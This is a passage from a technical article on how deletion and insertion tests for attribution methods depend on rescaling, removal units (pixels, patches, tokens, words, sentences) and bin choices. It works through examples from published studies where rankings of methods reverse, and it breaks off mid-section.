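Each scale has a weakness. A probability can fall because another class's logit rises, even if the model's evidence for the original class hasn't changed. If the logit for "dog" stays at 5 while grey squares raise the logit for "checkerboard" from 0 to 6, the probability of "dog" drops from 0.99 to 0.27. A single logit avoids this, but it can change without affecting the prediction, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Accuracy is the easiest to interpret but the least sensitive, because a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.4 doesn't change it if no other class exceeds 0.4.

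Differences between scores also have the same units as the output, as *MCIR* (2026) notes when it sets tolerances for comparing curves. A gap of 0.02 may be worth discussing for probabilities, but it is negligible for logits that range from 4.6 to −4.6.

Models that predict a quantity need a different vertical axis, because the prediction for a blank input may be higher than the prediction for the original input. *GNN-VIEW* plots the absolute change in the prediction, so a good order should produce a large area. Opposite effects can still cancel. If the two most important entries contribute +3 and −3, removing both returns the prediction to its starting point, and the curve falls back to zero even though the ranking was right.

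### Rescaling and averaging

Confidence varies between images, so some evaluators divide each curve by its starting output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives a condition under which rescaling can't change a ranking. The paper's condition allows multiplying the score by a positive factor and adding a constant, both of which may depend on the input and the model but not on the explanation. Dividing by the starting output meets this condition for each image separately. The average over several images can still change:

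| | Starting output | Area for J | Area for K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first image | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| second image | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| average of the raw areas | | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| divide each area by its start, then average | | 0.417 | 0.400 |
| average the curves, then divide by the average start | | 0.375 | 0.400 |

J wins unless the evaluator rescales before averaging. Rescaling gives the second image, where the model is uncertain, as much weight as the first, where it is confident. That may be what the evaluator wants, but it also magnifies small fluctuations in images with very low starting outputs. If the output starts at 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 covers half the scale.

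Dividing each curve by its own highest value violates the condition, because the highest value depends on the attribution method. Suppose one method produces outputs of 0.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and another produces 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The raw areas are 0.433 and 0.400, so the second method is better, since a lower area is better here. After division by 0.8 and 0.6, the areas are 0.54 and 0.67, and the first method ranks higher because its first removal raised the model's output and so increased the divisor.

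Schulz and colleagues rescale with averages over the whole validation set:

$$s(x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) - b}{t_1 - b},$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the target class, $t_1$ is the model's average top probability on intact images and $b$ is its average output on completely degraded ones. All images and methods share these two constants, so the ranking of methods on one model stays the same. The purpose is to make scores from different models easier to compare.

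Edin and colleagues go further and normalise every input by the best and worst scores that any order could achieve:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the minimum. The paper motivates the formula with two linear models whose exact attributions are known. One weights its four features 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other weights them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Perfect attributions have an AOPC of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies on fewer features. For real text classifiers, the highest achievable AOPC was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another.

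Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order, and 12 features can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. With a beam of five, they needed about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The same search on the 196 patches of a vision transformer would take roughly 190,000 model runs per image.

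Normalisation usually makes little difference to how attribution methods rank on one model. Across five text data sets, the rank correlation between raw and normalised results was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods and 0.25 to 1.0 for models. Normalisation therefore matters much more when a paper claims that one model is easier to explain than another.

### The area between the LeRF and MoRF curves

Schulz and colleagues combine the two removal orders into one score. They argue that the MoRF curve rewards finding tiles that disrupt the network, whether or not those tiles contain meaningful evidence, while the LeRF curve rewards finding areas sufficient for the classification. Their score is the same quantity as Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain (SRG). For complete removal in $n$ equal steps,

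$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left[f\left(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\right)\right].$$

In the four-quarter example, this is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The curves meet at both ends, so the difference is the same with left, right or trapezoidal sums.

The random baseline $R$ drops out as well. Blücher and colleagues split the score into two gains over random order:

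$$\mathrm{SRG} = \left(R - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}\right) + \left(\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}} - R\right).$$

If $R$ is 0.55, the gains in the example are 0.25 for MoRF and 0.15 for LeRF. If $R$ is 0.45, they are 0.15 and 0.25, and the total is still 0.40. For outputs between 0 and 1, the MoRF gain can't exceed $R$ and the LeRF gain can't exceed $1-R$, so a high baseline leaves more room for differences between MoRF curves and less for differences between LeRF curves. Blücher and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where the spread between methods had a correlation of 0.88 with the baseline for MoRF and −0.92 for LeRF. They also found the combined score more stable across settings.

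Hama and colleagues arrived at a similar score from regression. They first measured the area between each curve and a straight line joining its end points. Random orders average zero on this measure if every feature contributes independently, but they may not if features interact. Suppose two parts of an image carry the same evidence and the model needs only one of them. Removing either part leaves the output at 1 and removing both lowers it to 0, so even a random order stays above the straight line. The straight line therefore can't replace a random baseline. Adding the areas for the two opposite orders solves the problem, because random orders then average zero however the features interact.

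Early stopping weakens the symmetric score. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) measures both curves up to 20% removed and divides each area by 0.20 to get the average output over that range. But removing the lowest-scored 20% may barely affect the model, in which case the LeRF curve is nearly flat for every method and the MoRF curve determines most of the ranking. The curves also no longer meet at the right-hand end, so the choice of integration rule affects the score again.

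Some papers report insertion minus deletion instead. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, report 0.822 − 0.257 = 0.565 for their method on a small vision transformer. This difference equals the SRG only with complete removal and a single filler, the conditions under which MoRF insertion matches LeRF deletion.

The definition of deletion also needs checking. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* defines the deletion curve by removing the highest-scored features last and subtracting the resulting score from 1. If both curves use the same filler, the insertion and deletion areas then add up to 1. Their difference is twice the insertion area minus 1, so it ranks methods exactly as insertion alone does and contains no MoRF information.

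Two methods can have the same correctly computed SRG but different strengths. A method with areas of 0.70 and 0.30 scores 0.40, and so does one with areas of 0.85 and 0.45. The first is better at finding regions whose removal disrupts the prediction, while the second is better at finding regions that can be removed without harming it. A table that lists both areas beside the SRG lets readers choose the right method for their purpose.

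## Choosing tokens, words or sentences in text

Text is already divided into words and sentences, but a language model receives it as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces, called subword tokens. For example, "film" may be one token, while "unwatchable" may become "un", "watch" and "able". Most attribution methods score tokens, so an evaluator who removes words or sentences must first combine the token scores within each one.

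### What the model receives when part of a word is missing

If the evaluator deletes the token "un" from the review "The film was unwatchable", the model receives "The film was watchable". A sentiment classifier's probability for "negative" may then fall further than if the evaluator had deleted the whole word, because "The film was" expresses no opinion. Part of the drop comes from the new word rather than the loss of the old one.

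Masking replaces the token with a placeholder. Models such as BERT were trained to predict masked tokens from their neighbours, so they can easily recover "un" in "unwatchable" from "watch" and "able", much as an image classifier can fill in a pixel from the surrounding ones. Masking all three pieces removes this clue, though three masks in a row still reveal that the word was long. Masking also keeps later tokens in place, whereas deletion shifts them all to earlier positions.

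Some models have no mask token. For GPT-2, Edin and colleagues used the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a text stops. The model does not usually process texts with dozens of these markers in the middle.

Two toy models from Edin and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can matter when tokens interact. Each model has four inputs, which can stand for two words of two tokens each. The first word contributes 0.7 to the output and the second 0.3. In one model, a word contributes if either of its tokens is present, and in the other it needs both. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order can reach. Edin and colleagues calculated the values for single tokens, and those for whole words follow from the same formulas.

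| Removal unit | Either piece is enough | Both pieces are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single token | 0.325 to 0.600 | 0.650 to 0.925 |
| whole word | 0.650 to 0.850 | 0.650 to 0.850 |

With tokens as units, the worst order on the second model scores higher than the best order on the first. With words as units, both models have the same range of scores, because they differ only in how they respond to half a word.

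### From token scores to word and sentence scores

Gradient methods need a pooling step even for a single token, because the model represents each token as a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, and the method scores every number. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares two ways of combining these scores, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares).

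They argue that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores in an English sentence and its translation, and they scored methods by this consistency. They used two multilingual models and translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the average rank correlation was 0.06 when pooling with the mean and 0.72 with the norm. Switching from the mean to the norm moved the method from sixth to first among the eight they tested. Plain gradient saliency stayed near 0.57 with either because it takes absolute values before pooling, so positive and negative values cannot cancel.

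The norm discards signs, however, so a deletion test that ranks words by it may delete some early even though they count against the prediction. Ranking image patches by absolute value has the same drawback.

The next step is to combine the tokens of a word. Suppose a reviewer calls the film *Koyaanisqatsi* "dull" and "unwatchable", and the tokenizer splits the title into five pieces:

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
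| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koyaanisqatsi | 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| unwatchable | 0.27, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| dull | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each rule removes a different word first. The sum ranks the title above both opinion words, mainly because the tokenizer had no entry for the title and split it into several tokens. As with superpixels of unequal size, summing can still be right for a curve measured in words, if the scores add up to the change in output. If the scores are unsigned and don't add up to that change, summing favours long words.

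Taking the maximum also favours long units, though less strongly. If the scores are pure noise of typical size σ, the highest of five scores is about 1.2σ on average, and the highest of thirty is about 2.0σ. This hardly matters for words, but a long sentence can outrank a short one because of noise alone.

The choice between summing and averaging token scores also arises for sentences. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) sums attention weights, which are the shares of attention a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Using the mean instead can reverse the ranking of two sentences. For example, a sentence with 40 tokens scoring 0.004 each has a higher sum than a sentence with 8 tokens scoring 0.015 each (0.16 to 0.12), but a lower mean.

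### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the ERASER bins

The most widely used deletion scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the tokens that an explanation selects and $f$ the model's probability for the class it predicted. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

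Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after removing the selected tokens, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.30 without the selected tokens and 0.85 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because a "sufficient" explanation gets a low number.

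Most attribution methods give every token a score and select nothing, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average length of the passages that people had marked as evidence in each data set. They also wanted a score that could be compared across data sets whose average length ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens. For this they removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and averaged the drops:

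$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{6}\left(0 + d_{1} + d_{5} + d_{10} + d_{20} + d_{50}\right),$$

where $d_{5}$ is the drop after removing the top 5%, and the zero stands for the intact text. They called the five levels bins.

In a short text, the percentages don't correspond to whole tokens:

| Bin | 20 tokens, exact | 20 tokens, rounded down | 20 tokens, rounded up | 300 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
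| 1% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 60 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 150 |

For the 20-token text, rounding down leaves the first bin empty, which adds a second zero to the average. Rounding up makes the first two bins identical, so the top token counts twice. If removing that token lowers the probability by 0.30, the two averages differ by 0.30/6 = 0.05. Rounding up therefore raises the scores of methods that rank the most important token first.

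The effect is larger on e-SNLI, where inputs average 16 tokens and the bins come to 0.16, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 tokens. Rounding down leaves two bins empty, so the score can't exceed 0.50 even if removing one token takes the probability from 1 to 0. Rounding up raises that limit to 0.83. DeYoung and colleagues report comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random order on this data set. LIME's lead is large, but the gap of 0.024 between attention and random order is small enough for a rounding rule to matter.

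### The weight of small removals

The bins are also unevenly spaced, and a plain average ignores the spacing. The table compares the plain average's weights with those of a trapezoidal area from 0 to 50% on an evenly spaced axis. It also lists the drops for two hypothetical methods, L and M.

| Share removed | Weight in plain average | Weight in area | Drop for L | Drop for M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
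| 0% | 17% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 17% | 9% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 17% | 15% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 17% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 17% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

L scores higher on the plain average, 0.29 to 0.28, but M scores higher on the area, 0.49 to 0.40. The plain average gives two thirds of its weight to the levels up to 10%, while the area gives them 30%. Extra weight on small removals is reasonable if readers will see only a few highlighted words. But the plain average covers only five chosen levels, so it shouldn't be compared with an area under an evenly sampled curve.

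Sufficiency uses the same bins but keeps the top-scored tokens instead of removing them. Keeping the top 1% removes 99% of the text, so all five sufficiency measurements come from texts that have lost at least half their tokens, while the comprehensiveness measurements come from texts that keep at least half. Edin and colleagues instead define sufficiency as the average drop when tokens are removed in order from lowest-scored to highest-scored, measured after every token. Their version covers the whole range of removal, so its values aren't comparable with ERASER's, even on the same model and texts.

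### Fixed counts and percentages

Some newer studies use a fixed number of tokens. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, look at the top five because people usually attend to only a few causes of an event, and repeat their analysis with three and nine. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the top K tokens with zeros in one test, and those of all the other tokens in a second. These two tests correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency at a single level.

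Five tokens are a quarter of a 20-token text but only 0.07% of a 7,000-token one. The longer text may state the same fact several times, so removing five tokens may not change the model's output even if the method ranked them correctly. Removing a fixed percentage of tokens avoids this, but 1% of 7,000 tokens is 70 highlights, more than most people will read. Whether the number or the percentage is fixed, an average over texts of very different lengths therefore combines results from different tests.

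*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measures the change in the log-probability of the correct next token. It combines the three measurements with the trapezoidal rule, which accounts for the uneven spacing by giving them weights of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Because the smallest level is 5%, the top five tokens in a 100-token passage are always replaced together, and their order doesn't affect the score.

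| Study | Tokens removed | Filler | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeYoung and colleagues | top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% | none (deleted) | plain average |
| Edin and colleagues | one more at each step, to the end | mask token | average over all steps |
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | top K | zero vectors | change at one level |
| Liu and colleagues | top 5, 10 and 20% | zero vectors | trapezoidal area |

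Liu and colleagues tested their new gradient-based methods on six language models, using 1,000 passages from each of two data sets. The new methods significantly beat the best established one in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. On the smallest Llama model and LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, random order scored −0.26, the gradient multiplied by the input −1.28 and the best new methods −1.32, where more negative is better. The lead over random order is large enough to hold for almost any choice of levels. The lead of 0.04 over the older gradient method is worth checking with a 1% level included, because a difference in the first few tokens would show there.

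### Sentence units for long prompts and answers

Removing one token at a time takes a lot of computation when the text is long. The customer-service simulations that Tang and colleagues use average about 7,000 tokens, so a complete curve for one of them takes about 7,000 runs of a large model. The conversations in their other set average about 2,100 tokens but have a median of only 77 sentences, so a complete sentence-level curve is practical.

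Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, compute faithfulness curves for language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replace prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measure the probability of the original answer. In one data set, each prompt has nine facts and an instruction to list some of them. Replacing one sentence removes about a tenth of the prompt, so the test can't show whether a method found the right name or date within that sentence.

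One of the methods Walker and Ewetz compare, called perturbation, scores each sentence by replacing it with end-of-sequence tokens, and the deletion test replaces sentences the same way. On long questions with Llama 3 8B, perturbation had a deletion area of 0.341, against 0.474 for Integrated Gradients (lower is better). Some of that lead may come from using the same unit and filler as the test, as with occlusion on 8×8 tiles. The paper's main result avoids this problem because it compares each method with an extended version that uses the same units but also follows influence through the sentences the model has already written. The extended version had the lower area in every comparison on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

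*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to whole sentences but reverses their directions, so reading its scores by the ERASER convention would rank the methods backwards. In this paper, a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, which makes sense if both scores measure how much of the original answer remains.

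The length of the answer matters as well. Sun and colleagues explain only the first token of a multi-token answer, and they suspect that this makes some of their scores noisy. *Tracing the Evidence* uses the whole generated text and takes the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't push the score towards zero. But the mean can hide a large change in one important part of the answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.90 each, and removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of one decisive number to 0.001. The geometric mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.84, much less than the probability of the number itself.

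*Tracing the Evidence* also removes tokens in a fixed number of groups and never lets the deletion curve rise. If the rescaled outputs are 1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the 0.7 becomes 0.4 and the area drops from 0.475 to 0.40. This rule favours methods with erratic curves, because a single low measurement caps every later value. It also makes the score depend more on group size, because smaller groups mean more measurements and so more chances to record a dip.

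Using sentences as units can make it practical to compute normalised AOPC exactly. The metric needs the best and worst scores that any removal order can produce. Edin and colleagues approximated these with a beam search, but their beam of five was too small for news articles with a median of 37 words, which needed a beam of 1,000. They suspect that some tokens affect the model only when they are removed together. Ten sentences can be removed in 3.6 million orders, but there are only 1,024 possible sets of removed sentences. Running the model once for each set is enough to find the exact best and worst scores, provided the filler doesn't depend on the removal order.

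### Sentence and word units in *Tokengeist*

Among these studies, only Tang and colleagues directly compare text units. Their system traces a claim in a conversation with an AI agent back, turn by turn, to the user message or tool result it came from. At each step, an attribution method scores segments of the earlier text, and each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring segment.

One comparison of sentences and single words as segments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three attribution methods. Averaged attention takes the mean over all of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights. AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns a weight for each head from experiments that remove parts of the text. AttnTrace runs the model on random subsets of the context and combines the results. The samples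 were small, with 62 claims from 10 conversations in the ConFETTI data set and 60 claims from 10 simulations in TauBench.

Averaged attention worked better with sentences than with words. The accuracy of its traced links, measured as an F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.16 higher on ConFETTI and 0.13 higher on TauBench. AT2 scored 0.11 higher with sentences on ConFETTI but had mixed results on TauBench. AttnTrace did better with words. On TauBench, its F1 score was 0.07 higher and it found 28 percentage points more of the original sources, but it needed much more computation.

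Tang and colleagues attribute the first result to attention concentrating on punctuation and other common tokens. Because a turn gets the score of its highest-scoring segment, one comma with a weight of 0.05 can outrank ten informative words with weights of 0.012 each. When weights are summed over sentences, the ten words score 0.12 together and rank above the comma. The experiment therefore changed the pooling as well as the unit, and word scores might have done better if they had been combined into turns differently.

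On TauBench, switching from sentences to words changed the gap between averaged attention and AttnTrace by 0.20. In the main evaluation, which used sentences and a much larger sample, averaged attention led by 0.32 on the same model. A shift of 0.20 would narrow that lead but not reverse it, and ten simulations are too few to conclude much more.

The scores also measure how well a method recovers sources that annotators, mostly language models, had identified, which a deletion curve does not measure. For TauBench, the model being explained hadn't written the conversations. Walker and Ewetz ran both kinds of test on maths questions, where they knew which sentences the answer required. On Qwen 3 8B, Integrated Gradients gave an appropriate share of the credit to 58% of the required sentences and perturbation to 23%. Yet their deletion areas were 0.204 and 0.195, a slight advantage for perturbation.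 A unit that helps a method find known sources may therefore not improve its deletion score.

None of these studies tests whether the ranking of attribution methods changes when a deletion test removes words instead of tokens. Edin and colleagues could have tested this with their eight methods, twelve models and five data sets, but they removed only tokens. The ranking seems most likely to change between a method that concentrates a word's score on one token and a method that spreads it evenly across the word's tokens. When tokens are removed, the first method breaks up many words early in the curve, while the second tends to remove them whole. This difference disappears if the evaluator sums the token scores for each word and removes whole words.

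## Reported cases where the ranking of methods reversed

A ranking reversal is evidence about granularity only if the removal unit or the step size changed while the model, the images and the replacement method stayed the same. The gap between the methods must also be larger than a different sample of images could produce. Researchers often change several settings at once, so a reported reversal may have little to do with patch size or step size even when both changed.

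### A reversal from tile size alone

Schulz and colleagues ran the same removal test with 8×8 and 14×14 tiles to evaluate their own attribution method, which inserts an information bottleneck into a trained network. The bottleneck mixes noise into the output of an intermediate layer, and a search finds the noise pattern that removes the most information while the network still classifies the image correctly. Regions that aren't needed for the prediction become pure noise and score close to zero. A parameter β sets how strongly the search favours noise over a confident prediction. The per-sample version repeats the search for every image, while the readout version trains a second network to predict the noise pattern.

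Guided Grad-CAM was the closest competing method. It multiplies a smooth Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, which is a sharp gradient map computed by setting negative values to zero during the backward pass.

The table gives the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so higher is better and random order scores 0. The bottleneck's β is 1/k for the per-sample version and 10/k for the readout version, where k is the number of values in the layer's output.

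| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 | ResNet-50, 14×14 | VGG-16, 8×8 | VGG-16, 14×14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bottleneck, per-sample | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.581 | 0.583 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| bottleneck, readout | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.536 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| LRP (better of two variants) | – | – | 0.471 | 0.486 |
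| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| occlusion with 14×14 patches | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| occlusion with 8×8 patches | 0.162 | 0.130 | 0.267 | 0.258 |

On ResNet-50, the per-sample bottleneck leads Guided Grad-CAM by 0.008 with 8×8 tiles and trails it by 0.004 with the larger tiles. The same reversal occurs with β = 10/k, the value found by the paper's grid search (0.572 against 0.565 with the small tiles, 0.571 against 0.577 with the large ones). The reversal also affects the paper's main claim, that the new methods beat every baseline in five of six settings (three kinds of test on two networks). The one exception is this test on ResNet-50, and with only 8×8 tiles the new methods would have won there too.

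The reversal that Schulz and colleagues report would probably appear again in another sample of the same size, even though the gaps are only 0.004 and 0.008. They give no confidence intervals, but they used the full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images. If the difference between two methods' scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across images, which is a high estimate for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.0013. The lead of 0.008 is then six standard errors and the deficit of 0.004 is three. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.45 before the smaller gap fell within two standard errors. Still, a difference this small hardly matters to someone choosing a method.

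Larger tiles also mean fewer measurements, 256 per curve instead of 784. The error limit for the trapezoidal rule is about 0.0006 per curve with the small tiles and 0.002 with the large ones. Comparing two methods at two tile sizes involves eight curves, since each score uses a LeRF and a MoRF curve. Even if all eight errors were at their limits and in the same direction, they would total about 0.010, less than the 0.012 swing between the two methods. Coarser sampling therefore can't explain the whole reversal, and it probably explains almost none of it.

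Pooling is a better explanation. A 14×14 tile combines three times as many pixels as an 8×8 tile, so the change should help noisy maps but not smooth ones. Across the two networks, absolute gradients, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) gained between 0.012 and 0.036. Grad-CAM gained 0.005 and 0.007. The per-sample bottleneck, which smooths its noise pattern during the search, changed by at most 0.003. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from a gradient map, so larger tiles let it catch up with a smooth method whose score barely changed.

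The readout result on VGG-16 calls for more caution. Readout moves from below Grad-CAM to above it, and the gaps of 0.020 and 0.019 are far larger than sampling noise. But its score rose by 0.046, more than any other in the comparison, while on ResNet-50 it didn't change at all. Noise reduction doesn't obviously explain such a large rise for a smooth map. The new value, 0.536, is also the readout score in both ResNet-50 columns, so a copying error is possible and the case needs a rerun before anyone relies on it.

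Schulz and colleagues chose the bottleneck's settings by maximising the score on this same removal test, but used the original authors' settings for the other methods. They don't report which tile size they used for tuning. If it was 8×8, part of the bottleneck's lead at that size may come from the tuning.

Most of the ranking stayed the same when the tile size changed. The ResNet-50 comparison has 14 entries, counting variants and random order. Of the 91 pairs, two changed order and one tied pair was no longer tied. On VGG-16, three of 136 pairs changed order. Readout moved above Grad-CAM, and guided backpropagation moved above both variants of LRP. In all five reversals, the two methods were within 0.03 of each other at both tile sizes.

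Occlusion maps scored higher when their patch size matched the test's tile size. On ResNet-50, maps made with 8×8 patches scored 0.162 on 8×8 tiles and 0.130 on 14×14 tiles. Maps made with 14×14 patches also did slightly better on 14×14 tiles. But the 14×14 maps beat the 8×8 maps in both tests, so the gain from matching sizes was too small to change the ranking.

A ranking can also be wrong even when it is stable. Guided backpropagation beat Integrated Gradients in all four columns. But Schulz and colleagues found in a separate check that guided backpropagation maps stayed similar after a large share of the network's weights had been replaced with random values. They conclude that the method does not explain the network's predictions faithfully.

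### Forty settings with different numbers of superpixels

Blücher and colleagues varied the unit over a much wider range, but they also varied other factors. They combined four numbers of superpixels (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) with five replacement methods and two ResNet50 classifiers, for a total of 40 settings, all with the same segment shape. In each setting, they used 100 ImageNet images to rank LRP, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input and random order. They also ranked versions of saliency and Integrated Gradients that average over noisy copies of the image.

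The 40 settings produced 17 different MoRF rankings and 23 different LeRF rankings. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could promote any method by picking a setting that suits it.

The counts alone are enough to show that the number of superpixels mattered. Five replacement methods and two classifiers make ten combinations, and each combination appears with four numbers of superpixels. If the number of superpixels never affected the ranking, each combination would produce one ranking, and there could be at most ten in total. The same reasoning works for the other two design choices:

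| Design choice | Most rankings possible if it had no effect | MoRF (17 found) | LeRF (23 found) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| number of superpixels | 10 | must have mattered | must have mattered |
| replacement method | 8 | must have mattered | must have mattered |
| classifier | 20 | may not have mattered | must have mattered |

Each combination can contribute at most three extra rankings, so the number of superpixels changed the MoRF ranking in at least three of the ten combinations and the LeRF ranking in at least five. However, three of the five replacement methods involve random draws, so two runs with identical settings could also rank methods with similar scores differently.

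The number of distinct rankings can make the disagreement look worse than it is. A swap between the fifth and sixth methods counts as a new ranking, just as a change of winner does, and four methods with nearly equal scores have 24 possible orders. Near ties are also hard to resolve with 100 images, because the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed above gives a standard error of 0.03 for a difference. In the final benchmark by Blücher and colleagues, gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients differed by only 0.02.

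Some changes did affect the top of the ranking. In the paper's opening example, Integrated Gradients ranked ahead of LRP and saliency in a MoRF test when the segments were filled with content from a random training image, but last of the three when a diffusion model filled them. This example changes the replacement method, not the number of superpixels.

Blücher and colleagues compared the influence of the three choices by measuring how closely each ranking agreed with the most common one, giving extra weight to the top places. They then correlated this agreement with each choice. Sorting the settings at random gives correlations that typically differ from zero by about 0.16.

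| Design choice | Correlation, MoRF | Correlation, LeRF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| number of superpixels | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| replacement method | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| classifier | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The tie at 0.57 overstates the effect of the replacement method. The numbers from 25 to 5,000 have a natural order, but the replacement methods don't, so Blücher and colleagues tried every order of the methods and kept the highest correlation. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, and the highest correlation among these would typically be almost 0.3 even if the choice of method had no effect.

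Every number of superpixels appears equally often with every replacement method and classifier, so the squares of the figures can be added if the figures are ordinary linear correlations. In that case, the three choices together account for about 70% of the variation in agreement for MoRF and 50% for LeRF. The number of superpixels accounts for 32 of those percentage points for MoRF and 28 for LeRF.

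The rest comes from noise and from effects that a single correlation misses. One such effect is likely here, because the best number of superpixels depends on the filler. Pooling the fillers can partly cancel an influence that changes direction between them, so 0.57 may understate how much the number of superpixels matters.

The reliability score (the random baseline) predicted MoRF agreement better than any single design choice, with a correlation of 0.79. MoRF rankings agreed completely in the settings with the highest reliability, while random order beat established methods in the settings with the lowest. This suggests that the number of superpixels changes the ranking largely by changing how much any removal damages the image. LeRF rankings showed a less regular pattern and agreed most at medium reliability.

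When Blücher and colleagues used the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves instead, the same 40 settings gave only seven rankings. The remaining swaps involved neighbouring methods and those near the bottom. Across the settings, the standard deviation of LRP's score was about 0.02 on this combined measure and about 0.11 for its gain over random order in either removal order alone. Seven rankings are too few for the counting argument to prove that any particular one of the three choices still affected the ranking.

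The experiment can't separate the effect of superpixel size from that of step size, because each removal takes away about 4% of the image with 25 superpixels but 0.02% with 5,000.

### Pixels and patches at almost the same step size

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the removal unit. It compared 14 evaluation metrics from the Quantus library, including two versions of the deletion test. Pixel Flipping removed single pixels in 224 batches. Selectivity removed 14×14-pixel patches, of which a 224×224 image contains 256. The researchers chose this patch size to give the two tests similar numbers of steps. Each step covers 0.45% of the image in Pixel Flipping and 0.39% in Selectivity, so any difference in the rankings should come mainly from the unit and the pooling it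 requires.

The experiments covered nine attribution methods and three dummy maps unrelated to the model's reasoning: random values, the output of an edge detector, and a bright spot in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR10 images with another ResNet-50. The patches were reduced to 2×2 pixels for the smaller CIFAR10 images.

Stassin and colleagues measured agreement between two tests with Kendall's τ. If the tests put $p$ pairs of methods in the same order and $q$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

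$$\tau = \frac{p - q}{p + q}.$$

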